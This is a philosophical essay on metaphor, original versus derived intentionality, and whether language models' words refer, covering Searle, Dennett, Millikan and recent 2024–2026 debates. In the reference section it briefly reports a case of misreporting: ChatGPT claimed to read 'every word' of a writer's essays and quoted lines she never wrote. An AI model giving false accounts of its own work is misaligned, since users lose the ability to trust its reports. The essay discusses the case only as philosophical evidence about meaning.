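These experiments measured preferences and reaction times, so they are only indirect evidence of what people had in mind. Still, they count against the assumption that anyone who uses a conventional metaphor must be thinking of its source. As a metaphor ages, people can stop thinking of its source and use it as an ordinary literal description, but the target stays the same. The thought that a gene is a blueprint is about a gene, whether the thinker is comparing it to a drawing or just classifying it.

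### Figures that pick out the object

In "Juliet is the sun", the name "Juliet" picks out the object, and what Romeo says about her is figurative. In other sentences, the words that pick out the object are figurative, as when "the lion" stands for Achilles in "The lion rushed". Ancient writers mostly thought of metaphor in this way, as a term that temporarily stands for something new.

In Aristotle's example, a poet uses "old age" in a passage about the course of a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reader's task as solving an equation. Old age is the last stage of a life, so here it must stand for the evening, the last stage of a day. The reader has to work out the figure to find out what the poet is talking about, and someone who missed it would be thinking about the wrong thing.

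A figure of speech in this position can also refer to two objects at once. As Romeo dies of the poison he has bought, he says, "O true apothecary! Thy drugs are quick." He seems to be speaking both literally to the man who sold it to him and figuratively to death.

Suppose a councillor points at a derelict house and says, "That festering sore must go." A doctor could say the same words about a wound, so whether a listener takes them literally can determine what he thinks they are about. But the councillor is pointing, so even a listener who didn't understand the metaphor could see that she meant the house.

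The metaphor matters more if the councillor says in a meeting, "The festering sore on Mill Street must go." Suppose Mill Street has a derelict house and a handsome old church. Listeners have to work out which building is like a sore, and they will probably choose the house because it is ugly and spoils its surroundings. If they are right, the way she thinks of the house has guided them to it, much as a literal description would. But she may have meant the church, which she hates. Her thought was then about the church, and the metaphor misled her listeners.

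Metonymy is a figure of speech in which a word for one thing stands for something connected with it. The American linguist Geoffrey Nunberg popularized the example of a waiter who says, "The ham sandwich wants his bill," meaning the customer who ordered the sandwich. The word "his" agrees with the customer, because a sandwich would take "its". Nunberg also noticed that a waiter can say "That french fries is getting impatient" about one customer, although "french fries" is plural.

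This figure works differently from Romeo's. The waiter is thinking of the customer as the man who ordered the sandwich, which is literally true, and not as a sandwich or as someone who resembles one. His thought may therefore be literal even though his words are figurative. "The ham sandwich" now refers to a person instead of a sandwich, but the waiter's thought was about the customer from the start. A new colleague who doesn't know this way of talking may think the waiter means a sandwich and look for one.

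Some metonymies don't change what a thought is about. A driver who says "I am parked out back" means that her car is parked there, but Nunberg argued that "I" still stands for the driver. She can say "I am parked out back and have been waiting for fifteen minutes", but "I am parked out back and may not start" would be odd. On his view, the figurative part is "parked out back", which here means something like having a car parked there. If she holds up her key and says "This is parked out back", she can add "and may not start", because "this" stands for the car.

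### Make-believe

The American philosopher Kendall Walton connects metaphor with games of make-believe. In one of his examples, children in a wood pretend that tree stumps are bears. He calls the stumps props, real things that determine what is true in the game. If a stump is behind a bush, then in the game a bear is behind the bush, even if none of the children knows the stump is there.

A child who looks at a stump and says "That bear is huge" is pretending that the stump is a bear. In Anscombe's terms, the stump is the real object of the child's thought, though the child thinks of it as a bear. The child is like the hunter who took his father for a stag, except that the child is not mistaken. If another child points at an empty clearing and makes up a bear there, that child's thought has no real object.

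A prop doesn't always become what people are thinking about. Walton also counts novels as props, because their words determine what readers should imagine. But someone reading *Anna Karenina* does not imagine that the book in her hands is a Russian woman, so her thoughts of Anna are not about the book.

Walton suggests that "Juliet is the sun" calls to mind a game in which Juliet is a prop for the sun. Listeners work out what about her would make her the sun in that game, and Romeo attributes those features to her. Stock reports that Camp objected in a later paper that children who pretend some mud is a pie are interested in the pie, and that thinking about the mud would spoil the game. Romeo, by contrast, is interested in Juliet, and the sun matters to him only because of her.

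Walton answers this well by distinguishing games people play for the sake of the story from games that help them think about the props. People who say that an Italian town is on the arch of the boot are pretending that Italy is a boot, but they are interested in Italy. It is less clear that they need to imagine anything. Stock points out that someone who says "You are really clever" sarcastically does not believe it, but need not be imagining it either. Walton allows that a speaker may allude to a game without playing it, which makes his view more plausible but weakens the connection between metaphor and imagination.

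### Hearing music as sad

Some philosophers hold that metaphor can be part of what people hear, as well as how they think. Listeners hear a melody rise, fall or hurry forward, although nothing in the room moves in that way. The British philosopher Roger Scruton argued that someone who hears only a series of pitches, without this movement, does not hear them as music, and that no literal description could replace the metaphor.

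The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke gives a more detailed account, in which people can hear music metaphorically as sad without having to think that it is like a sad person. Similarly, someone looking at a painting of a row of pots may see them as a group of people without comparing the two. For Peacocke, the metaphor helps shape the listener's experience, but the listener does not think about the metaphor.

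One reason for doubt is that "high" and "rise" are very old metaphors for sound. If metaphors often become literal second meanings, a rising melody may simply be one whose pitch increases, and hearing it rise may be an ordinary case of hearing what is there. This is fairly convincing for pitch but less so for sadness, because "sad" does not seem to have a second meaning defined by the features of sad music. Many slow, quiet pieces in a minor key sound peaceful rather than sad.

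Whichever view is right, the music is still the object. A listener who hears a cello piece as sad is listening to the piece and does not mistakenly believe it has feelings. Another listener may hear the same piece as calm. Farsi speakers call high notes thin and low notes thick, but they can hear and discuss the same notes as people who call them high and low.

### When a figure changes the object

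How a figure of speech bears on what a thought is about depends on whether it helps to pick out the object or describes something the thinker has already picked out. Romeo has Juliet in mind before he thinks of her as the sun, so if he thought of her as a rose or a jewel instead, he would still be thinking of Juliet, but in a different way. The same is true of most metaphors and similes, games that use a real prop, and metonymies such as "I am parked out back".

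Figures such as "old age" in the poem, "the ham sandwich" and "the festering sore on Mill Street" can determine what the words refer to and what a listener thinks about. If the waiter had said "the bowl of soup" instead, his colleague would have thought of a different customer. But the waiter would still have had the same customer in mind, because he had to be thinking of a customer before he could choose a figure for him. So figures of this kind change what the words refer to and what listeners think about more often than they change what the speaker is thinking about.

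Make-believe without a prop is different again, because the imagining does not start from a real thing. If a child making up a story from nothing changes the bear into a wolf, the child is now thinking of a different animal, rather than thinking of the same animal in a new way. No real object connects the two thoughts and makes them about the same thing.

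## Original and derived intentionality

Children can make a tree stump stand for a bear by agreeing that it does, and a map stands for a town in a similar way. The lines on a map of Salzburg are about its streets because a mapmaker drew them to represent those streets and walkers read them that way. If the wind happened to blow the same lines into a sand dune, they would not be about Salzburg.

The map's intentionality is derived. *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality* (Oreffo, 2019) defines a representation as derived if part of what makes it represent something is the fact that some other representation represents something. The map is about Salzburg partly because the mapmaker's thoughts were. A belief seems different. If Ava believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, her belief is about the tower whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers call this intentionality original,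 or sometimes intrinsic.

The figures "22°C" on a thermometer's display are about the temperature because people gave them that meaning. But something inside the thermometer also varies with the temperature, whether or not anyone looks. The American philosopher Fred Dretske called this kind of connection natural meaning. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) explains in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that natural meaning can't be false. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring doesn't indicate that someone is pressing the button, even though the bell was designed to indicate that. To call a thermometer wrong, we need a standard that it has failed to meet, and that standard comes from the people who made it. Keshet (2026) adds in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows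 the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning.

Under Oreffo's definition, even a person's thoughts may be partly derived. Putnam relies on other people for what his word "elm" refers to, and if his thoughts about elms depend on them in the same way, those thoughts are partly derived. So someone can derive some intentionality from others and still be a thinker. It matters more whether he also has some of his own, as Putnam seems to when he looks at a tree and wonders what kind it is.

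The distinction matters for machines because people readily find meaning in what machines produce. Dennett describes a computer that answers typed questions from an encyclopedia loaded into it. Its answers are about dinosaurs and rivers for the same reason that the printed pages were. If a language model is like this, its sentence "Salzburg is in Austria" can be true and useful without showing that the machine has any thought of Salzburg.

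Even if the meaning of a machine's sentence is derived, there could still be a thought behind it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that the meaning of human language also derives from the intentionality of speakers' minds. A person's words and a machine's words could therefore both have derived meaning even if only the person had thoughts of her own. To find out whether a language model has thoughts of its own, we have to look at its activations as well as its sentences.

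### Wanting water but not H₂O

Searle is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether running a program is enough for understanding, but he also argued separately that original intentionality depends on consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* contrasts the feeling of falling off a branch with a leaf's fall, which is not like anything for the leaf.

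Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which come to this:

1. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspects and not others.
2. The aspect must be an aspect for the subject, and not just for an observer.
3. Facts about behaviour or the brain, described from outside, cannot settle which aspect it is.
4. While a state is unconscious, there are no other facts about it.
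5. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only by being able to cause a conscious thought that has it.
6. So only states that are conscious, or could be, have original intentionality.

Searle uses the term "aspectual shape" for the way a mental state presents its object, which is close to what Frege called sense. A man who has never heard of H₂O may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Water and H₂O are the same substance, so the difference must lie in how he thinks of it.

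To defend the third premise, Searle argues that anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O, so the man's search does not show which he wants. We could ask him, and he might say yes to "water" and no to "H₂O", but then we would need to know what he means by those words. A perfect brain scanner would not be enough either, because we would still need a law connecting the pattern of firing neurons with a desire for water. Searle's claim is that facts of this kind don't make the man's desire a desire for water rather than for H₂O, which is a separate matter from how we find out what he wants.

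The fourth premise concerns cases such as a man in dreamless sleep, who still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Only neurons are at work in him, and Searle thinks neurons have no aspects. The man has the belief because his brain could produce the conscious thought, just as a bottle on a shelf can contain poison without poisoning anyone. The fatty insulation around his nerve fibres also helps him think, but it could never become a thought, so it is not an unconscious mental state.

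The principle depends on what it means to say that a state "could" be conscious. Searle allows that repression or brain damage may keep a state from ever becoming conscious. But if any imaginable possibility counted, the principle would exclude almost nothing, because in that sense even an amoeba could perhaps be conscious. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, therefore suggests that a state could be conscious if the laws of psychology allow it.

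### Whether dispositions can separate them

Kriegel considers the third premise the most contentious. Searle is right that whatever brings the man water also brings him H₂O, but we can also consider what the man would do in other circumstances. Offered one glass labelled "water" and another labelled "H₂O", he would take the first. If someone told him that H₂O is water, he would accept either. If he thought a glass contained water, he would infer that it would quench his thirst, but not that it contained hydrogen. A chemist who wanted H₂O for an experiment would choose and infer differently. An observer can describe all these dispositions, and together they seem to distinguish the desire for water from the desire for H₂O.

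Searle could reply that labels and answers need interpreting too. For example, the man may refuse "H₂O" because he thinks it names a poison. This is a fair point about any one answer, but much less convincing about everything the man would say, infer and do.

An example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, which Searle also uses, further supports the premise. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so anything in the brain that responds to rabbits also responds to attached rabbit parts. Quine argued that inference doesn't settle which of the two someone is thinking of. Someone thinking of parts should count more of them, because one rabbit has many parts, but Quine held that we could reinterpret the thinker's words for "one" and "same" so that everything he said would still be true.

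So dispositions may leave some strange alternatives open, but it is not clear that consciousness rules them out. Kriegel asks what gives a conscious thought of rabbits its aspect. If it is a subtle natural relation between the brain and rabbits, an unconscious state could stand in that relation too. If it is something outside nature, Searle's argument requires him to give up the view that the mind is part of nature, which he does not want to do. A defender of Searle can answer that people who think of rabbits just know that they don't mean rabbit parts. That is hard to deny, but this knowledge may be one more disposition, to say "rabbits" and reject "attached rabbit parts" when asked. The third premise is therefore unproven for rabbits and probably false for water and H₂O.

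*Consciousness and the first person* challenges the second premise, objecting that Searle simply assumes that a subject's point of view must be conscious. If a creature could have a point of view without being conscious, something could matter to it under one aspect and not another, even though there would be nothing it was like to be that creature.

### States that could not be conscious

The conclusion also has difficulties. Searle imagines people who look for water and whose brains are in exactly the state ours are in when we want it, but who can never become aware of wanting it. He says they do want water and that something is blocking their awareness.

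This reply may let in too much. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer", and if they learned a new verb "to bling", they would pronounce "blinger" like "singer". They seem to follow a rule without being aware of it. We can imagine other people who are aware of following the rule and whose brains are in the same state as these speakers' brains when they do. By Searle's reasoning, the first speakers' awareness of the rule is merely blocked. Yet he wanted to exclude such rules, which linguists and psychologists often treat as unconscious mental states that nobody could bring to consciousness.

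Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle never explains why original intentionality should require consciousness. His argument, they say, gives no more reason to choose consciousness than relative humidity. They also point out that people with a word on the tip of the tongue often guess its first letter and number of syllables correctly, so an unconscious memory of the word seems to be guiding them. If the memory became conscious, it would affect them very differently, perhaps so differently that it would be another mental state. In that case the original state is about a word but could not have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical, but their complaint that Searle offers no explanation is more serious.

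### Experience as the source of aboutness

The theory of phenomenal intentionality tries to explain this. In 2002 the American philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that what an experience is like can be enough to make it about something. On this view, if a brain in a vat received signals that gave it experiences exactly like yours, it would seem to see a room and would have thoughts about tables and weather, as you do, although it had never encountered any. They accepted that the thinker's surroundings also help determine whether a thought refers to H₂O or to XYZ, but held that a more basic kind of aboutness comes from experience alone. Many who accept phenomenal intentionality, including Kriegel in his later work, add that all other aboutness depends on this kind.

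The view that only conscious states have original intentionality is most plausible for perception. Oreffo considers someone looking straight at a round disk. It seems her experience could not stay the same while presenting the disk as square, so what the experience is like seems to determine how it presents the disk. This shows that experience is enough for some aboutness, but not that all aboutness requires it. Oreffo accepts the close connection between experience and content but challenges the view.

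The main objection comes from unconscious beliefs. In one of Searle's examples, a hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after he wakes. The man does so, and explains that he may have lost his watch there. He seems to be acting on the hypnotist's order, but he has no experience of obeying it.

Kriegel later replied that an unconscious state is about something if an ideal interpreter, who knows all the relevant facts, would interpret it that way. The interpreter's own thoughts are conscious, so all aboutness still derives from experience. But this makes the man's unconscious intention rather like a map, which gets its meaning from someone else. That is hard to accept, because his intention makes him crawl whether or not anyone interprets him. Searle at least explains the intention by a fact about the man himself, namely that his brain could have produced a conscious thought of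 the order.

### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett rejects the assumption behind both views, that the intentionality of human thoughts is original rather than derived. His example is a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a physical state, Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we call that an error. But nothing in the machinery makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. It counts as a quarter detector only because its makers and owners want quarters.

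Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as quarters, and vending machines can't tell the two apart. The machine works as before, but state Q now counts as correct when it follows a balboa and as an error when it follows an American quarter. Dennett thinks that what Q means when the first balboa drops in depends on how the machine got there, and that there is no further fact inside the machine to discover. If the owner of a drinks franchise picked the machine for its ability to detect balboas, Q already means that a balboa has arrived. If the machine came to Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing.

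Most philosophers would accept this about a coin machine, but Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose someone moves Jones to a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is one of the local animals? Dennett holds there need not be an answer.

He argues for this with a science-fiction story. Someone wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401, so he builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and over four centuries it may take up projects that its owner would have hated. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so do the robot's plans. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, human beings are also survival machines, which natural selection built to preserve their genes. So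 if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours must be as well.

Dennett's comparison is persuasive, but it does not quite establish his conclusion. By Oreffo's definition, derived intentionality has to come from something that itself represents. The robot's designer had plans, but Dennett says that natural selection represents nothing. If so, our thoughts have an evolutionary history, but their intentionality is not derived. The comparison instead suggests that being designed does not by itself prevent the robot from having thoughts of its own. Searle would still deny that it has any unless it could be conscious.

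Dennett also reports Dretske's intermediate view that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, although it could not have any when it was first built. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning, when a state is still getting its meaning, and later use, when it can be wrong, and that nothing marks the end of learning. For language models, there often is something like a marked end, because developers usually stop adjusting the network's numbers before they release it. But this doesn't settle what, if anything, its states came to be about during training.

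### What a signal is for

In a 1984 book, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan derived aboutness from biological function. She calls this a thing's proper function, which is roughly what its ancestors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. So pumping is a heart's function, even if the heart is too diseased to pump.

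Some things can perform their function only if they match the world in a certain way. A signal from a frog's eye makes the frog snap. Snapping fed its ancestors when there was food in front of them, so on Millikan's account the signal is about food. If a scientist throws a lead pellet and the frog snaps at it, the signal is false. Unlike Dretske's natural meaning, functions can therefore explain error, and they do so without appealing to an interpreter or to consciousness.

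It is unclear how precise such functions are. We could also say that the signal is about flies, or about small dark moving things, since these usually go together in the frog's pond. For Millikan, the signal's content depends on what the frog needed from it, which was food. This is a good reason to reject "small dark moving things", because darkness and movement do not feed a frog. But it does not distinguish water from H₂O, because an animal that evolved to find one also evolved to find the other. The function account therefore has to explain aspects in some further way, such as by how an animal uses its signals.

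Another objection is that Millikan's theory makes having beliefs depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate would walk to his house and talk to his friends, but it would have no ancestors, so none of its states would have a proper function. Millikan accepted that it would have no beliefs. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject her theory, although the coin machine that arrives in Panama by accident makes her answer seem less strange.

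### Language models in recent debate

Papers from 2026 apply the distinction to language models with opposite results. Keshet argues that such models have only derived intentionality, and so can't be morally responsible for what they produce. One reason is that training rewards predicting the next token, not truth or understanding. Another is that the model picks each token by a weighted random draw, which is not a decision. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because they produce those steps in the same way.

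The point about random draws holds for decisions, but it has little to do with aboutness. The draw happens only after the network has computed its probabilities, and a developer can replace it with a rule that always takes the most probable token. The argument from training is also incomplete, because what a process rewards does not determine everything it produces. Natural selection favoured creatures that reproduced, not creatures with true beliefs, but it still produced creatures with beliefs.

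The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to argue that the words language models produce have intentionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if he is right, this would not justify saying that the models have mental states. That seems correct, since the words in a book also have truth conditions, and a book has no mental states.

On the other side, Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. Choi starts with a measure of a system *S*:

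*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

*N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce (none helps to predict another), and *C* is the length of a complete description of the system. A printed multiplication table must grow with the number of sums it covers, so its score falls towards zero. A method for multiplying numbers of any size can stay the same length while its outputs increase without limit. Choi says that a system of the second kind knows its subject, and that its intentionality is just the fixed structure that produces the outputs. On this account, current language models qualify, because people can recognize such a structure from what the models write.

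Choi describes this as a rival to Searle's position, not a refutation of it. The measure separates general methods from stored answers, but it does little to establish what a system's states are about. The coin machine has the same structure in Panama as in the United States, yet its states are supposed to mean different things in the two countries. Choi answers that a structure has meaning only together with a specified domain, such as arithmetic or chess. But if the users specify the domain, what the outputs are about again depends on the users, which is what "derived" means here.

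### If a machine is not conscious

Suppose that a certain machine is not conscious. The views disagree about what follows.

| View | What it implies about the machine's states |
|---|---|
| Searle | If they could not become conscious either, they are about things only for the people who use the machine. |
| All aboutness comes from experience | They have no original intentionality, but they may have a derived kind. |
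| Dennett | They can be about things in the same sense as human thoughts, which have no original intentionality either. |
| Millikan | They can be about things if they have the right functions. |
| Dretske | They can have original intentionality if they acquired their functions through learning. |
| Choi | They have intentionality if the machine has a fixed structure that covers the domain. |

On the second view, a machine's states could still be about things. If an unconscious human belief is about Denver because an ideal interpreter would say it is, the interpreter might say the same about a state inside a machine. That state would then be about Denver in the same way as a sleeper's belief, but the machine, unlike the sleeper, would never have original intentionality.

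Searle's view depends on whether the machine could be conscious, rather than whether it is. Kriegel's test appeals to the laws of psychology, and nobody knows what those laws would be for a language model. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that nothing can have intentional states if it never has, and never could have, any conscious ones. This principle is weaker than Searle's because it allows people to have as many deeply unconscious beliefs as psychologists need. It would still rule out thoughts in a machine that could never be conscious, however well it answered questions, though Fodor and Lepore add that neither they nor Searle can say why the principle should be true.

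## Reference: whether a language model's words refer

Suppose a chatbot, asked about the history of logic, writes "Peano was Italian." The sentence is true if "Peano" refers to Giuseppe Peano, the mathematician known for his axioms, but if the name refers to nobody, there is nobody for the sentence to be true of. Whether the name refers is a separate question from whether the model has Peano in mind.

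Baggio and Murphy (2024) point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that if names in machine-written text do not refer, we cannot say that a machine-written biography of Peano is partly true and partly false. Complaints that chatbots say false things also depend on whether their words refer. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss this exchange in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* and observe that anyone who calls such replies false assumes that the replies mean something.

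### Ants in the sand

The case against reference is that a language model trained on text encounters only strings, and the way strings are arranged does not settle what they stand for. The model encounters the string "Peano" near other strings, such as "axioms", but it never encounters Peano. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines an artificial language whose words stand for nothing. A model trained on enough text in this language would probably predict the next word very well and write convincing new passages, even though those passages would not be about anything.

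In a 1981 book, Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and is not trying to draw anyone, so Putnam held that the track does not depict him, even if a passer-by sees Churchill in it. Ants could also happen to trace the words "Peano was Italian". Sceptics about reference in language models say that a model's sentence refers to Peano no more than the ants' tracks do. A model that also takes in images has more connection to apples than this comparison suggests, but there are no photographs of Aristotle to connect it to him.

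### Luke's text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare the ants with a student called Luke. Luke has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong, because Gödel proved it. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." As in Kripke's examples, he has said something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano. Their argument about language models can be put in four steps:

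1. Someone who knows almost nothing about a thing can refer to it with a word, if his use of the word goes back through a chain of other uses to that thing.
2. The text used to train language models comes from people whose words belong to such chains.
3. When a model produces a word, it continues the chain, as Luke does with a name he has just read.
4. So the model's words can refer, however little the model knows about the things they refer to.

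The sceptic says the model has only strings. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories, and that Luke could refer to Peano without knowing the history of the name "Peano".

They are more tentative about whether a model continues the chain. In support of the idea that it does, they say that models take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. Izzy learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and eventually writes about Peano. Most people would say that he refers to Peano. This is a good case for thinking that isolation does not prevent reference. But Izzy wants to get out and presumably means what he writes, so a sceptic can accept that his words refer and still deny that a model's do.

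### Why "water" does not mean oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against the claim that a chain of uses is enough for reference. He argues that to explain why one thing is so rather than another, we have to cite something that made the difference. Paresis, for example, develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. If John has paresis and José does not, the fact that only John had untreated syphilis helps explain why.

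The history of the word "water" can explain in this way why people on Earth use it for H₂O rather than Putnam's XYZ, which played no part in that history. But it cannot explain why they use the word for H₂O rather than oxygen. All H₂O contains oxygen, so oxygen has also been present throughout the word's history.

Chemists do not call pure oxygen "water", so experts' usage might settle what the word refers to, but Ostertag answers that chemists use it differently for different purposes. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but one studying the effects of isotopes may need something more specific. Other speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and the word's history alone does not explain how they could.

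This is a version of the qua-problem, which also arises for names, since Peano's head was present whenever anyone met Peano. Ostertag is right that history alone does not explain how "water" came to refer to water. But this is a weaker objection to the argument about language models, because a model only has to inherit the word's reference. Something had already singled out H₂O long before anyone trained a model, perhaps the way early speakers thought about what they drank.

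Ostertag makes a stronger point about inheriting words. According to Kripke, a speaker who picks up a word from others must intend to use it with the same reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Whether words or people refer

Baggio and Murphy accept that the argument from chains has some force for names and for words such as "electron". But they doubt that "democracy" or "love" can be traced back to any thing in the world, and "here" in a chatbot's reply has no obvious place to refer to. Their more basic objection is internalist. They hold that words prompt mental operations in the people who hear them, and that only people refer. Luke's message and the ants' track look the same, but we treat them differently because we suspect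 that a person meant something by the message.

If they are right, "Peano" in the model's reply does not refer, but "Peano" in Luke's message does not refer on its own either. To keep machine-written text open to criticism, they suggest that it is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. This is a sensible rule for readers, but it does not distinguish the model from the ants, because the ants' sentence would also have been about Peano if a person had written it.

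Baggio and Murphy also consider a model trained only on photographs of ant tracks that happened to spell English sentences. They evidently think that its fluency would be no evidence about whether its words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the history of those tracks does not lead back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentences written by people would differ only in where its training data came from, which is what Mandelkern and Linzen think matters.

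### Bats, boots and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. They think language models lack such intentions, and conclude that nothing the models produce has any meaning.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a sports bat, so they assume she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners had no reason to interpret it that way. They argue that this applies to all words. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about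 footwear in Canadian English, so its meaning depends on which language the speaker intends to use.

They don't require speakers to think about conventions. Sita only needs a concept of the animal that corresponds to the word and explains why she said it. Mandelkern and Linzen also consider what a speaker has to intend. They reject the view that people must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. They find it more plausible that people need only intend, perhaps without being able to say so, to use a word as their community does. Even small children manage this, but they leave open whether language models can.

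Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that they can't, because of how models work:

- Tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning.
- The token for "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Training only teaches a model to predict tokens.
- The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in it marks its input as language.

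The point about "bat" is true only of the numbers that enter the network. Later layers change them according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on the language model BERT, in which the numbers for different senses of a word formed separate clusters. As for tokens, Stone and Stojnić note that human speech doesn't come divided into words either. "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", and listeners have to work out where the words begin and end. So a model may well be able to distinguish the two meanings of "bat". But that is not the same as intending one of them, and it is far from clear what would count as such an intention in a model.

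Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that machine-written text has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If a chatbot outputs "bats can fly", we take "bats" to mean the animals because that makes the answer relevant and informative. This explains well how people could learn from meaningless text. But it also implies that ChatGPT didn't tell Guinzburg anything about her essays, and so didn't tell her anything false about them.

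### Externalism without human-like intentions

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that theories of reference have mistaken features of human speakers for requirements on reference itself. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they adapt Evans's theory of names and propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. On their account, "Peano" refers to Peano because he is the main source of the information given under that name in the training text, and the model does not have to intend anything.

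Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information under that name, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could answer that these are different names with the same spelling, and that the conversation determines which one is in use. Luke's article seems a harder case. If it were the only text that mentioned Peano, the main source of its information would arguably be Gödel, who produced the proof. Under the principle, the name would then wrongly refer to Gödel, whereas a chain of uses would link it to Peano.

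In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider adapting other theories too. For example, if a theory bases meaning on perception and action, a system's inputs and outputs might take their place. They also consider whether meaning in machines could depend on something quite unlike what it depends on in people. In later work, they credit ChatGPT with beliefs and desires as well. Philosophers should not assume that every feature of human speech is essential to meaning. But if they may replace any requirement that a machine fails to meet, we should expect the machine to pass.

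### Producers, consumers and the purpose of words

Grindrod instead uses existing theories of public language. He doubts that predicting text gives a model thoughts about the world, but argues that its words can still have meaning because they belong to a language that is already meaningful.

One of these theories comes from Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can meet and recognize the thing named, and so add new information about it. Consumers rely on information that others have passed on, as everyone now does with Aristotle. Grindrod thinks language models are only ever consumers, but that consumers still use names in the full sense. Evans also thought speakers must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, a requirement Grindrod drops. A model connected to a camera might become a producer if it could recognize a thing and report something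 new about it.

According to the other theory, Millikan's, words survive because they serve both speakers and hearers, for instance by letting one person tell another about Peano. On Grindrod's reading, a word is meaningful on a given occasion if this function helps explain why it appeared. The function doesn't help explain the ants' track, which is a coincidence, but it does help explain why a model produces "Peano", because people's reasons for using the name shaped the patterns the model learned.

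Grindrod thinks a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one would fail this test, since it would capture too little of why people use words. But such a program also produces "Peano" because people wrote it, and it is unclear how much of their reasons a program would need to capture to pass.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a conflict between three claims: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires intentions to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots' language is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement of intentions, arguing that it does not hold even for people.

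Stone and Stojnić's evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae* may say "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point. They hold that which word a person produces depends on which item her language system selects, and on the chain of uses that links that item to the coining of the word. On their view, the conventions of the language then give the word its meaning.

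This view also accounts for Kripke's example of an aardvark named Napoleon. On this view, the aardvark's owner has created a second name with the same spelling, rather than using the emperor's name with a new intention, so "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the aardvark. It also implies that chatbots' words have ordinary meanings, because chatbots select words with the right histories, just as a computer's chess moves are real moves although the computer does not intend to follow the rules.

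Stone and Stojnić can also explain Sita's case by saying that she selected the word for the animal. Since she intended to use that word as well, her case does not help us choose between the two accounts. The quiz does, because the contestant selected a word without intending to use it, and the answer's meaning depended on the word selected. This is good evidence that speakers do not have to intend each word they use. But the contestant did intend to speak English and answer the question. Perhaps slips have meaning only because they occur while the speaker is doing something intentional. The chess comparison does not rule this out, because people built the program to play chess.

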